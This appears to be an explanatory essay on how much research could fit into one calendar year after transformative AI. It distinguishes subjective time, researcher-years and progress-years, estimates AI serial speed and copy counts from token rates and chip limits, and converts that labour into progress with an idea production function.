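# Calendar Time and Subjective Time After Transformative AI: Estimating How Many Years of Research Could Pass

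## What it means for years of research to fit into one calendar year

Human limits have always set the pace of research. A scientist trains for years, takes an hour or two to read a difficult paper, sleeps every night and retires after about forty years of work. The number of scientists grows only as fast as countries can educate and pay them. Transformative AI, meaning AI that can replace human researchers widely enough to change the overall pace of science and technology, would loosen all of these limits. Calendar time, the ordinary time we use to schedule elections and count our ages, would pass as before, but each year could hold far more research than it does now.

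Writers often express the speedup from transformative AI in years, such as ten years of thought in one year or a century of progress in a decade. These phrases can refer to different quantities, and two of those quantities can differ by a factor of a million within a single scenario.

### Why AI researchers need not keep to the calendar

An AI system can think faster than a person, and its serial speed is how many times faster it works through a single line of thought. A system with a serial speed of ten finishes in a day what takes a person ten days. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives physical reasons to expect high speeds. Digital components could run about ten million times faster than neurons and pass signals about two million times faster. Neither ratio is a serial speed, because an AI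 system may need many more steps than a brain to complete one thought.

AI systems are also easy to copy, whereas each human student has to be taught from scratch. Solomonoff (1985) observed in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that training a very intelligent machine would cost a great deal but training the next one would cost very little, since the contents of one machine's memory can be quickly copied to another. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, the number of such researchers depends on how much computing hardware exists to run them.

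A calendar year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time human job fills about 2,000 of them. An AI researcher that thought at human speed but never stopped would do more than four times as much work in a year as a full-time human researcher.

Running more AI researchers and running them faster both require computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that doubling the computing power available for running AI makes it possible to run more AI researchers or to give each one twice as much serial reasoning time. This choice affects what the researchers can achieve, but a simple total of their labour doesn't show which option was chosen.

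### Subjective time, researcher-years and progress-years

Suppose one million AI researchers, each working at ten times human speed, join ten million human researchers. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the AIs are as capable as the humans and work the same hours.

Subjective time is calendar time multiplied by serial speed. Each AI researcher in the example gets through ten subjective years in one calendar year. The term refers to working time and does not imply that the system is conscious. It applies to one mind at a time, so a million AI researchers working side by side for a year still get through only ten subjective years each.

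A researcher-year is the research labour that one human researcher supplies in a calendar year. The million AI researchers, at ten researcher-years each, supply ten million. The ten million humans also supply ten million, so the example describes parity, when AI systems together supply as much research labour as all human researchers and the total is twice what the humans supply alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar unit, measuring AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would make an equivalent contribution. That definition includes ability as well as speed, so an AI system much cleverer than a person would count for more than its speed alone implies.

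A progress-year is the amount of progress that people made in one calendar year of a stated reference period. The compression ratio is the number of progress-years achieved per calendar year, and it matters most for estimating how quickly the world would change. Neither of the other two quantities measures it. If progress rose in exact proportion to labour, the example would have a compression ratio of two, measured against the year before the AI researchers arrived. Someone who took ten subjective years to mean ten years of progress would then overestimate the pace fivefold. Proportionality is a convenient assumption, and progress may rise proportionally more or less than labour.

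One reason for doubt is that the same amount of labour can be divided differently between people and time. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that a hundred researchers with a century to work can do things that ten thousand researchers with a single year cannot. Both groups supply ten thousand researcher-years, but the smaller group can build each result on the last for a hundred years, while the larger one has to do nearly everything at once. In the running example, ten million AI researchers at human speed would bring about parity just as surely as one million at ten times human speed, but no line of thought among the ten million would advance by more than a year.

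*Superintelligence 5* compares speed with numbers using the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would. A group benefits from its size only where it can split the task, and its members lose time communicating. Groups have more varied knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could try several approaches in turn.

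Solomonoff, by contrast, expected a machine with *n* times the processing capacity to have much more than *n* times the scientific productivity. Human scientists share ideas mainly through speech, a narrow channel, while the parts of one large machine could have detailed access to each other's contents. He offered no measurement of this effect, and the running example, with its million separate researchers, does not assume it. But it is a reason to treat the researcher-year as a measure of input that captures little of how well the labour is organised.

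### Choosing the reference period and the field

"Ten years of progress" has a definite meaning only if we specify which ten years and what kind of progress. The three common measures are AI progress, general technological progress, and economic growth.

AI has recently been the fastest-moving field. Its progress is usually measured in effective training compute, which is the raw computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that raw computation in notable training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year and that better algorithms add a gain of about threefold, for a combined growth of more than tenfold a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* counts a tenfold gain as one year of AI progress. It estimates that, once AI systems can automate AI research, software efficiency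 could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before approaching its limits, which equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress by that measure.

The number of years depends heavily on which reference year is used. Much of the tenfold annual gain came from additional hardware, whereas the future gains in the estimate come from software alone. Measured against a year of software progress, at threefold a year, the same 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would be roughly 13 to 34 years. Both conversions are correct, but one counts years of combined hardware and software progress and the other counts years of software progress alone. A reader who sees only the number of years cannot tell which was used.

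*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* measures progress in technology as a whole against the last century. It claims that AI could drive a century of progress in a decade, which is a compression ratio of about ten. The paper imagines the developments of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. In that scenario, people first walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The comparison is easy to grasp but hard to make exact, because penicillin, the transistor and the theory of computation cannot be measured in a common unit. A compression ratio for technology as a whole therefore rests on a judgement that one long list of advances matters about as much as another.

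Such a ratio also averages over fields that would move at very different speeds. According to the paper, AI is likely to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, because researchers in these fields can make a lot of progress through reasoning and simulation. Speedups are likely to be smaller in high-energy particle physics and drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. A calendar year might therefore contain many progress-years of mathematics and only a few of medicine. The figure for medicine is more relevant to a drug regulator than the average across fields.

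Economic growth has the best statistics of the three, and forecasters have based a well-known definition on it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling the arrival of advanced AI a "slow takeoff" if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, gives this definition with a second condition, that an eight-year doubling should also precede a two-year one. Lukas Finnveden calculates in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) that if world output doubled in one year, growth would be about 30 times faster than it is now.

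World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year. If it doubled in one year, it would grow by 100 per cent, which is about 33 times the current rate, or roughly 30 times. The figure is smaller if we account for compounding. At 3 per cent a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so a year in which it doubles contains about 23 ordinary years of growth. The table applies both methods to the doubling times in the definition.

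| World output doubles in | Growth per year | Multiple of a 3 per cent growth rate | Ordinary years of growth per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.4 years | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 years | 9% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 years | 19% | 6 | 6 |
| 2 years | 41% | 14 | 12 |
| 1 year | 100% | 33 | 23 |

The two methods nearly agree at modest speeds but differ more at high ones, because an annual growth rate includes compounding within the year. The table's last column is the compression ratio defined above, with recent economic growth as the reference. Even a "slow" takeoff could be quick, since the economy would already be growing about six times as fast as it does today during the four-year doubling that qualifies the takeoff as slow. Bostrom used "slow" for a transition that takes decades or centuries.

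Finnveden adds that if technological growth also sped up 30-fold, a few years would bring all the technologies that would otherwise take a century. The arithmetic is right, but a 30-fold speed-up in output does not imply an equal speed-up in technology. An economy can grow quickly by producing more of what people already know how to make, and knowledge can advance quickly while output lags behind.

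*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes how gradual progress in AI may still cause a sudden jump in economic output, because the part of the economy that AI drives is too small at first to affect the total. Suppose this part starts at 1 per cent of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows at 3 per cent. Total growth in the first year is 4 per cent, which few people would notice. Seven years later it is above 50 per cent, although the AI-driven part has grown at the same rate throughout. People who followed the technology would see this steady trend, but governments that relied on output figures could learn late that the pace of research had changed.

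### Where the idea came from

Solomonoff, an early theorist of machine learning, set out the argument in 1985 with a small mathematical model. He imagined machines with the problem-solving capacity of a human scientist and asked what would happen once they worked on computer science. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and *R* the rate of spending on AI computers. Spending enlarges the community:

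dc/dt = R x

The community in turn makes computing cheaper:

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of constant size 1 would double the computing power per dollar every four years, the rate of improvement he assumed for his own time. That gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17. Together the two equations yield

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, that date is about 11 years away. Ten times the spending brings it within five years, while a tenth of the spending delays it to only 21 or 22 years away.

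Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He took it as a sign that the equations fail near that point, and settled for a scientific community at least 100 times its original size after the 11 years. To illustrate the effect of such growth, he listed the great advances of the previous 100 years, among them relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear fission, lasers and digital computers, and asked readers to imagine that all of them had arrived in one year. This assumes that progress grows in proportion to labour, so that 100 times the labour produces 100 progress-years in one calendar year. His model does not justify that assumption, because its equations describe the cost of computing and not discoveries in general.

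Eleven years later the argument reappeared in terms of speed. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced an online essay called *Staring Into the Singularity*, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes its central passage. In that passage, computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once the workers are AI systems running on the computers they improve, those two years become subjective years. The first doubling after AI reaches human level takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. The infinite series of doublings takes four calendar years in total.

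Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and credits Solomonoff with the original argument. He distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which machines design increasingly intelligent machines, and notes that either could happen without the other. A footnote adds that Solomonoff also discussed a population explosion, a rapid increase in the number of AI researchers. That term fits the 1985 equations better than "speed explosion" because they describe growth in the size of a community, not in the speed of its members. Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 essay obsolete and, according to Chalmers, stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

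Yudkowsky's 2008 essay contains a more careful version, which he offered purely as an illustration. It separates subjective time from calendar time, which he calls "sidereal" time. Suppose the engineers at a chip company run as software on their own chips. If computing speed grows exponentially with the subjective time *y* that engineers have spent on it, and subjective time passes in proportion to computing speed, then dy/dt = e^y, and *y* again becomes infinite at a finite date. Delays also shrink in calendar time, so if the engineers were stuck for ten subjective years while running at ten times human speed, people outside would wait one year for the breakthrough.

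Yudkowsky also used the case to test how strongly progress feeds back on itself. He guessed that if today's human engineers had much better computers, the time to the next generation of chips might fall from eighteen months to seventeen. If the engineers running as software were given chips from six doublings ahead, their progress, as outsiders measure it, would be 64 times faster. This contrast depends on the generous assumption that robots and sensors would speed up together with the engineers, so that experiments and construction never held them back. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic for this and other reasons, and considered it less interesting than the prospect of minds that are better as well as faster.

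The best-known description of a fast mind is Bostrom's "speed superintelligence", a system that can do all that a human mind can do, but much faster. His example, quoted in Milan (2024), *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and a teacup falling from a friend's hand would seem to take an hour or more to reach the carpet. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, which is roughly right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over 900 years.

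Subjective time leaves out the physical processes that faster thinking doesn't speed up. A mind fast enough to think for an hour while a cup falls doesn't make the cup fall any sooner, and it wouldn't make a chemical reaction finish or a patient recover any earlier. A thesis that consists of reading and argument might take an afternoon, but one that needs two harvests of wheat would take about as long as it does now.

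### From the pace of research to the pace of institutions

Solomonoff was already worried about what people would do with so many inventions at once. He thought societies had used nuclear energy badly even with many years to consider it. Sandberg (2018) sees faster computing bringing higher productivity and earlier results, but also a loss of control where people cannot keep track of rapid change. He adds that fast decisions may rest on very little data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to an ordinary century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

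An institution's decision time is the calendar time it needs to notice a development, decide what to do and act. If a parliament takes two years to pass a law on a new technology, then at a compression ratio of ten the technology advances by twenty progress-years before the law passes. At a ratio of two it advances by four, which may be uncomfortable but is not obviously unmanageable. The size of the ratio therefore matters a great deal, and it can't be inferred from how fast a mind thinks.

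An estimate of how many years of research could fit into one calendar year starts from how fast AI researchers think and how many of them can run, and converts their labour into progress. AI research needs separate treatment because the researchers there improve their own successors. The estimate must also account for the experiments, clinical trials and factories that take a fixed time however quickly anyone thinks, and it should be compared with the acceleration measured so far. The length of the fast period matters too, since a parliament might wait out six months of rapid change but not twenty years of it. The practical purpose of estimating both pace and duration is to judge which institutions could stay close to their present form, and whether the others would do better to slow the research or to speed up their own decisions.

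## Estimating how fast AI researchers think and how many there are

Today's language models reason by writing text, so a model's writing rate gives a first estimate of its serial speed. Engineers count the text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. *GPT-6 Astra*, a set of measurements by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives 45 to 49 tokens per second for the model OpenAI released in September 2026. The firm's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives about 62 for a model from Anthropic. OpenAI also offers selected customers up to 750 tokens per second from an earlier model, up to 14 times its standard rate, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026).

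### From writing speed to serial speed

An adult reads English silently at roughly 240 words a minute, speaks at about 150 and types at about 40. At 48 tokens per second, GPT-6 Astra writes 36 words a second, or 2,160 a minute. That is 9 times an adult's reading speed, 14 times their speaking speed and 54 times their typing speed.

Speaking speed is the most useful comparison because a model's written reasoning resembles a person thinking aloud, though the comparison is rough because people do much of their thinking without words. Comparing the model with human typing speed overstates its advantage, since typing rarely limits how fast a researcher works. Reading needs a separate estimate because a model processes a document's tokens in parallel and can read a long paper in seconds.

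Tokens per second is an imperfect measure of thinking speed, however, because a model may write a page to reach a conclusion that a person reaches in a sentence. On Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote 10.3 million tokens at its lowest effort setting and 54.3 million at its highest, and its score rose from 43 to 57. The last two points took 22 million tokens. A model can also finish a task sooner without writing faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task in simulated computer work, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Sol's standard rate, which works out to about 54 tokens per second, is slightly higher than Astra's.

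Speed estimates also need correcting for delays. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that a figure like 750 tokens per second covers only the writing of an answer, and leaves out reading the input, calling tools and communicating with outside systems. These delays add up for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, because each step waits for the one before, according to Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026). Long documents slow the writing too. When the chip company Cerebras ran a large Meta model in 2024, the rate fell from 969 tokens per second to 539 as the input grew from 1,000 tokens to 100,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras video shows AI writing code 75x faster* (2024).

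Consider a task that takes a human researcher an hour, made up of 45 minutes of thinking and 15 minutes of waiting for programs to run. Suppose GPT-6 Astra writes twice as many words as the person would need to think the task through. Its speed of 14 relative to speech then falls to about 7. The thinking takes a little over 6 minutes, the programs still take 15, and the whole task takes about 21 minutes. The AI is therefore 2.8 times as fast as the person. In general, if *s* is the AI's speed at thinking and *w* is the share of the human's time that goes on waiting, its speed on the whole task is

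1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

The table applies this formula to four services. The estimate for Claude Fable 5.2 combines the maximum values of two speed gains. The model's standard speed is up to 30 per cent higher than Fable 5.1's, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a fast mode that multiplies the speed by up to 2.5.

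| Service | Tokens per second | Speed relative to speech | Serial speed if half the words are wasted | Speed on a task that is one-quarter waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 48 | 14 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 19 | 9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to 200 | 60 | 30 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 | 113 | 3.9 |

Writing speed rises almost 16-fold from the first row to the last, but speed on the whole task rises only from 2.8 to 3.9, and it could not exceed 4 however fast the AI wrote. For an AI that worked on pure mathematics and never waited for a program, speed on the whole task would also rise almost 16-fold. The allowances for wasted words and waiting are illustrative, and both would differ between fields.

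Under these assumptions, the running example's serial speed of ten is close to what leading models already reach at standard rates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expected "powerful AI" to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He added that slow software or the physical world might limit it. Today's models cover most of his range when they only have to think, but waiting for software or physical processes puts them well below it.

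### What limits speed, and what speed costs

A language model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For each token, the chips must read from memory the parameters that token uses, which are numbers the model learned in training. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 49 billion, or 49 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H200 chip reads 4.8 terabytes a second. If the model's layers were split among several H200s working in turn, they could write at most 98 tokens a second for one user. The model's listed rate is 78 tokens a second, although it may run on different hardware.

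Engineers can raise this limit by splitting every layer across many chips that read their parts simultaneously. But the chips must combine their results at each layer, and adding chips doesn't shorten the time a signal takes to pass between them. Engineers can also have a small model guess the next few tokens, so that the large model checks several in one reading of its weights. Cerebras, whose hardware runs Ultrafast, puts processors and memory together on a chip the size of a silicon wafer, so less data has to move.

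Serving one user at a time leaves most of an ordinary chip's computing capacity unused. An H200 can do about 200 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but generating a token for a single user needs only one or two for each byte read. Operators therefore read the parameters once and use them for many users at once. A calculation in *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* suggests that models like DeepSeek's need 8,000 to 32,000 tokens in progress at the same time to use the chips fully. The "copies" of a model are many separate lines of work that share one set of parameters, but each needs its own working memory for the text so far, perhaps 10 gigabytes.

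A simplified case shows how speed trades against numbers. Spread the DeepSeek model over 64 H200 chips, so that each chip holds 25 gigabytes of parameters and the working memory of *n* copies. When many copies run together, they use nearly all the parameters between them, so each chip reads everything it holds at every step. Each copy then writes

4,800 / (25 + 10n)

tokens per second. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, enough for 11 copies. With 11 copies on each chip, every copy writes 36 tokens a second and the chip produces 391 in total. With four copies, each writes 74 and the total is 295. A single copy writes 137, which is also the chip's total. Going from 11 copies to one makes the remaining copy almost four times as fast but loses about two-thirds of the output. Delays between chips, which the formula ignores, would make the fastest setting less attractive still.

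Prices suggest a similar trade-off between speed and number of copies. Anthropic charges twice as much per token for Fable 5.2's fast mode, so a copy that writes 2.5 times as fast costs five times as much per hour. The same money would pay for five standard copies, which together write twice as much as the fast one. At that exchange rate, the hardware that runs one million AI researchers at ten times human speed could instead run five million at four times human speed, supplying 20 million researcher-years per calendar year instead of ten million. The exchange rate is approximate because prices depend on demand as well as cost. Still, an estimate should not combine the highest speed on offer with the largest number of copies, since the same hardware can't deliver both.

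### From computing power to numbers

The number of AI researchers that could run is the number of chips available for research times the number of copies on each chip. In the simplified case, each chip runs four copies that each write 74 tokens a second, about 11 times human speed after the same allowance for wasted words. One million AI researchers at roughly ten times human speed would need about 250,000 H200 chips. This assumes that a model of DeepSeek's size could do a researcher's job. Each chip would run fewer copies of a larger model.

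Only some of the world's AI chips would run AI researchers. Many are used to train new models, and many others to answer customers' questions about recipes or tax returns. If a tenth of the chips that run finished models were used for research, supporting the million researchers would take 2.5 million of those chips. Counting them all as research chips would make the estimated number of researchers ten times too high.

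William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, based largely on the stock of Nvidia chips, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. It also estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a model that scored better on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04. Multiplying the two rates implies that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4 per cent.

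If this rate held for a year after parity, AI labour in the running example would rise from 10 million researcher-years to 250 million, and total labour, including the humans, from 20 million to about 260 million. The calculation assumes that research keeps the same share of computing power and that every gain goes into running more copies of the same ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25-fold growth an underestimate, because developers could also make the AIs smarter, and they say that improvements added after a model's main training could raise the figure to 75. They don't expect the current pace to last, though, and project an average of a little over tenfold a year for the next decade unless AI systems speed up their own development.

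The tenfold fall in cost is the weaker half of the calculation because the price comparison uses a single knowledge test, and a small model that matches an older one on that test may not match it at research. The cost of a given ability continued to fall in 2026. A chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison shows DeepSeek V4 Flash completing test tasks for about 3 cents each, a tenth of the cost of several models with similar or lower scores. But prices for the most advanced models also rose. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If research needs the best model available, a new release could make each AI researcher more capable but reduce the number that a budget supports.

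AI companies also began to use more of their computing power for speed. Journal du Net lists fast modes that Anthropic and OpenAI launched in early 2026, and an agreement that will give OpenAI 750 megawatts of low-latency computing from Cerebras. Using hardware this way makes AI researchers faster instead of adding more of them, so the number of copies could grow less than 25-fold even if total computing power followed its earlier trend. Limited chip factory capacity may slow that trend. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that AI chips took about 15 per cent of factory capacity. If their use of capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it within about two years, although better chip designs would postpone that point.

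### More copies, faster copies or better ones

Improved software can make AI researchers faster and more skilled as well as more numerous. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered what would happen if better algorithms raised effective computing power a million-fold. He estimated that this might give 1,000 times more copies, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable, according to Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's paper for Forethought.

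Greenblatt's original post, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research), builds the estimate from tenfold increases in effective compute. Each increase gives three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a gain in skill like moving from 2,000th best in a profession to 100th best. Six increases give 729 times as many copies and 3.8 times the speed, which he rounds to 1,000 and 4. In the running example, one million AI researchers at ten times human speed would become one billion at forty times human speed, supplying 40 billion researcher-years per calendar year, not counting their greater skill.

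Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than his usual work, and presents this split between copies, speed and skill as one possible choice. Much of his evidence concerns skill, such as GPT-4 beating GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective computing power. His split would also lower the 25-fold growth rate. A tenfold gain in efficiency would increase labour 3.75 times, because the rest of the gain would make the researchers more skilled. With 2.5 times the hardware, labour would grow about ninefold a year.

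He starts with 20,000 copies running at 50 times human speed. He reached 50 by multiplying 3 for working all hours, 5 for direct speed, 2 for better coordination and 2 for varying the computing power or switching to a faster model, then rounding down from 60. Only the direct speed and perhaps the last factor count as serial speed. The 50 already includes the extra hours in an AI's working year, so multiplying it by those hours would count them twice.

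### When fast copies and slow copies are equivalent

Ten slow copies can replace one fast copy only if they can split the work, which is often possible in software. Hindustan Times reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (subordinate AI workers) for eight days. If 1,000 of them worked the whole time, a single copy at the same speed would have needed about 22 years to do the same work.

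Speed matters more when each experiment depends on the result of the last. OpenAI said research teams that normally start experiments overnight and review them in the morning could use Ultrafast to complete several rounds in a working day. Extra copies could run more experiments each night, but the team would still wait until morning to learn from them. In Forethought's simple model of AI research, thirty times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think thirty times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast. The gap follows from an assumption that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so it is not separate evidence that speed is worth more.

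The phrase "equal to a human researcher" is also ambiguous, because human researchers differ in ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that exceptional researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Greenblatt expects that by the time AI systems match top experts overall, they will be far better than people at some parts of a job. They could be worse at other parts, and adding copies with the same weakness may not help. Copies of one model also share the same training, so they are more likely than people who learned in different laboratories to make the same mistakes.

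Experienced researchers know things that their laboratories never wrote down, such as why an earlier experiment failed or which instrument gives unreliable readings. A new copy of an AI system lacks this knowledge, however fast it thinks. One way to account for such differences is to give researchers and AI systems the same sample of real tasks and compare how long each takes to produce work of equal quality, including the time people spend checking the work. This avoids converting tokens into thoughts, but the result applies only to tasks like those in the sample.

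## Converting research labour into years of progress

Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the rate of discovery. Some newcomers duplicate work that others are already doing, and each advance uses up an idea that was easier to find than the next one. Growth economists combine these two effects in an equation they call the idea production function. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use this version in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*:

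(dA/dt) / A = α S^λ A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology and *S* is research effort, here counted in researcher-years per calendar year. The left side is the growth rate of technology. The constant α converts the units and cancels when we compare one year with another.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding, the loss from adding researchers in parallel. If λ were 1, doubling research effort would double the growth rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so doubling effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.75, or about 1.7. The exponent β (beta) describes depletion, the rise in effort needed per advance as easier ideas run out. They set β at 2.4, so once the level of technology has doubled, the same research effort produces about a fifth of the original growth rate.

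These values also define a progress-year. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if rising effort exactly offsets depletion, which requires λ times the growth rate of *S* to equal β times the growth rate of *A*. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort normally grows 4 per cent a year, so technology grows by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent. They measure technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so a progress-year is a 1.25 per cent rise in that measure. Total factor productivity is a narrow measure of a century of discoveries, and Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that nobody should use it to measure innovation at all.

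### The evidence for crowding and depletion

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) provide the main evidence for depletion in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*. They compared research effort with results across firms, products and industries, and found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated that research effort across the American economy grew by 4.3 per cent a year from 1930 to 2015, while productivity growth did not speed up.

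If depletion alone explains why the extra effort brought no acceleration, β is 3.1. If λ is 0.75, crowding explains part of the lack of acceleration and β falls to 2.4. Many pairs of λ and β therefore fit the same history, so anyone who changes λ should normally change β too.

The estimate also depends on how economists count research effort. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wages of graduates, which misstates effort if the typical graduate has become less able. In their *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), two other wage measures give a β of 2.5 or 2.6 for the whole economy instead of 3.1. β varies much more between fields. It is about 0.2 for chip density and, depending on the measure of research, 3.8 or 6.4 for corn yields. Chips have a low β despite the 18-fold rise in researchers because density increased about two-million-fold over the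 same period, so each doubling required only a little more effort than the last. Corn yields improved far less for each increase in research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse have less evidence for λ. They took their value of 0.75 from Bloom and colleagues, who assumed it, and they cite work by the economists Charles Jones and John Williams suggesting that λ is above 0.5. Crowding is hard to measure because research effort and the level of technology have risen together, so falling productivity per researcher could come from either crowding or depletion.

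A third explanation is that the average researcher has become less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, note that the share of American workers in research more than doubled between 1960 and 2017. If the most able people tend to enter research first, this expansion must have drawn in less able people. Using data on earnings and on people who moved into or out of research, they estimate that researchers' average ability fell by about 49 per cent.

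Patent data support the same conclusion. In a 2026 supplement, Ekerdt and Wu compare inventors by the decade of their first patent. Patents by inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43 per cent fewer citations than those by inventors who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that differences in experience could explain some of the gap.

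MacAskill and Moorhouse read Ekerdt and Wu's 2024 paper as a reason to put λ closer to 1 for AI researchers, since extra copies of an AI system would be as able as the first. Ekerdt and Wu apply their correction to depletion instead and treat crowding as a separate effect. With productivity growing at 1.5 per cent a year, the correction lowers their estimate of β from 1.72 to 0.93. On either reading, extra AI labour would bring more progress than it would under the standard values.

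### Progress at parity

The idea production function gives a growth rate at each moment, so counting progress-years requires adding up growth over time. Let *A* and *S* both equal 1 at the start, which makes α equal to 0.0125. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A^2.4 and integrating gives

A^2.4 = 1 + 0.03 E

where *E* is the sum of S^0.75 over the period, with time in years. *E* is therefore total research effort after the loss from crowding. Since technology grows by 1.25 per cent in a progress-year, the number of progress-years is

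Y = ln(A) / 0.0125 = ln(1 + 0.03 E) / 0.03

As a check, if effort grows at its usual 4 per cent a year, ten calendar years contain exactly ten progress-years.

In the running example, the arrival of the AI researchers doubles total effort, so progress starts at 1.7 times its old rate. Over the first calendar year, each AI researcher works for ten subjective years, while technology advances by about 1.6 progress-years, slightly less than 1.7 because depletion has already begun to slow progress.

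The gain from parity alone is also limited in the long run. If AI and human labour each grew at 4 per cent a year after parity, the next ten calendar years would contain about 15 progress-years, and the rate would gradually return to one progress-year per calendar year. Research effort growing at 4 per cent doubles in about 17 years anyway, so a single sudden doubling moves technology at most about 17 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A lasting increase in the pace requires AI labour to keep growing much faster than human labour did.

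The equation has no separate term for serial speed, so one million fast researchers give the same result as ten million slow ones, although the fast group should duplicate less work. A rough correction is to apply crowding only to the number of researchers, which rises by a tenth, and to count the gain in average speed in full. This raises the starting rate from 1.7 to about 1.95. Even on this more generous assumption, ten subjective years per AI researcher correspond to less than two years of progress for the world.

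### How much effort a century in a decade requires

For technology to advance ten times as fast from the first day, S^0.75 must rise tenfold, so research effort, S, must immediately increase by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.

The initial jump in effort alone would not sustain this pace. With technology growing by 12.5 per cent a year, depletion would reduce the return on a given effort by about 2.4 × 12.5, or 30 per cent a year. Because of crowding, effort would have to grow by 30 / 0.75, or 40 per cent a year, to compensate. Ten years of 40 per cent growth would multiply effort by about 29. Together with the initial jump, this gives roughly 620 times the original effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse base on this figure their claim that a century of progress in a decade needs at least a 600-fold increase in effort.

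The figure of 620 was calculated by compounding the 40 per cent growth once a year, but the equation describes continuous change. Continuous growth at the same rate multiplies effort by about 55 in ten years, which raises the threshold to nearly 1,200. Later in their paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a round requirement of 1,000-fold, then raise it to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment.

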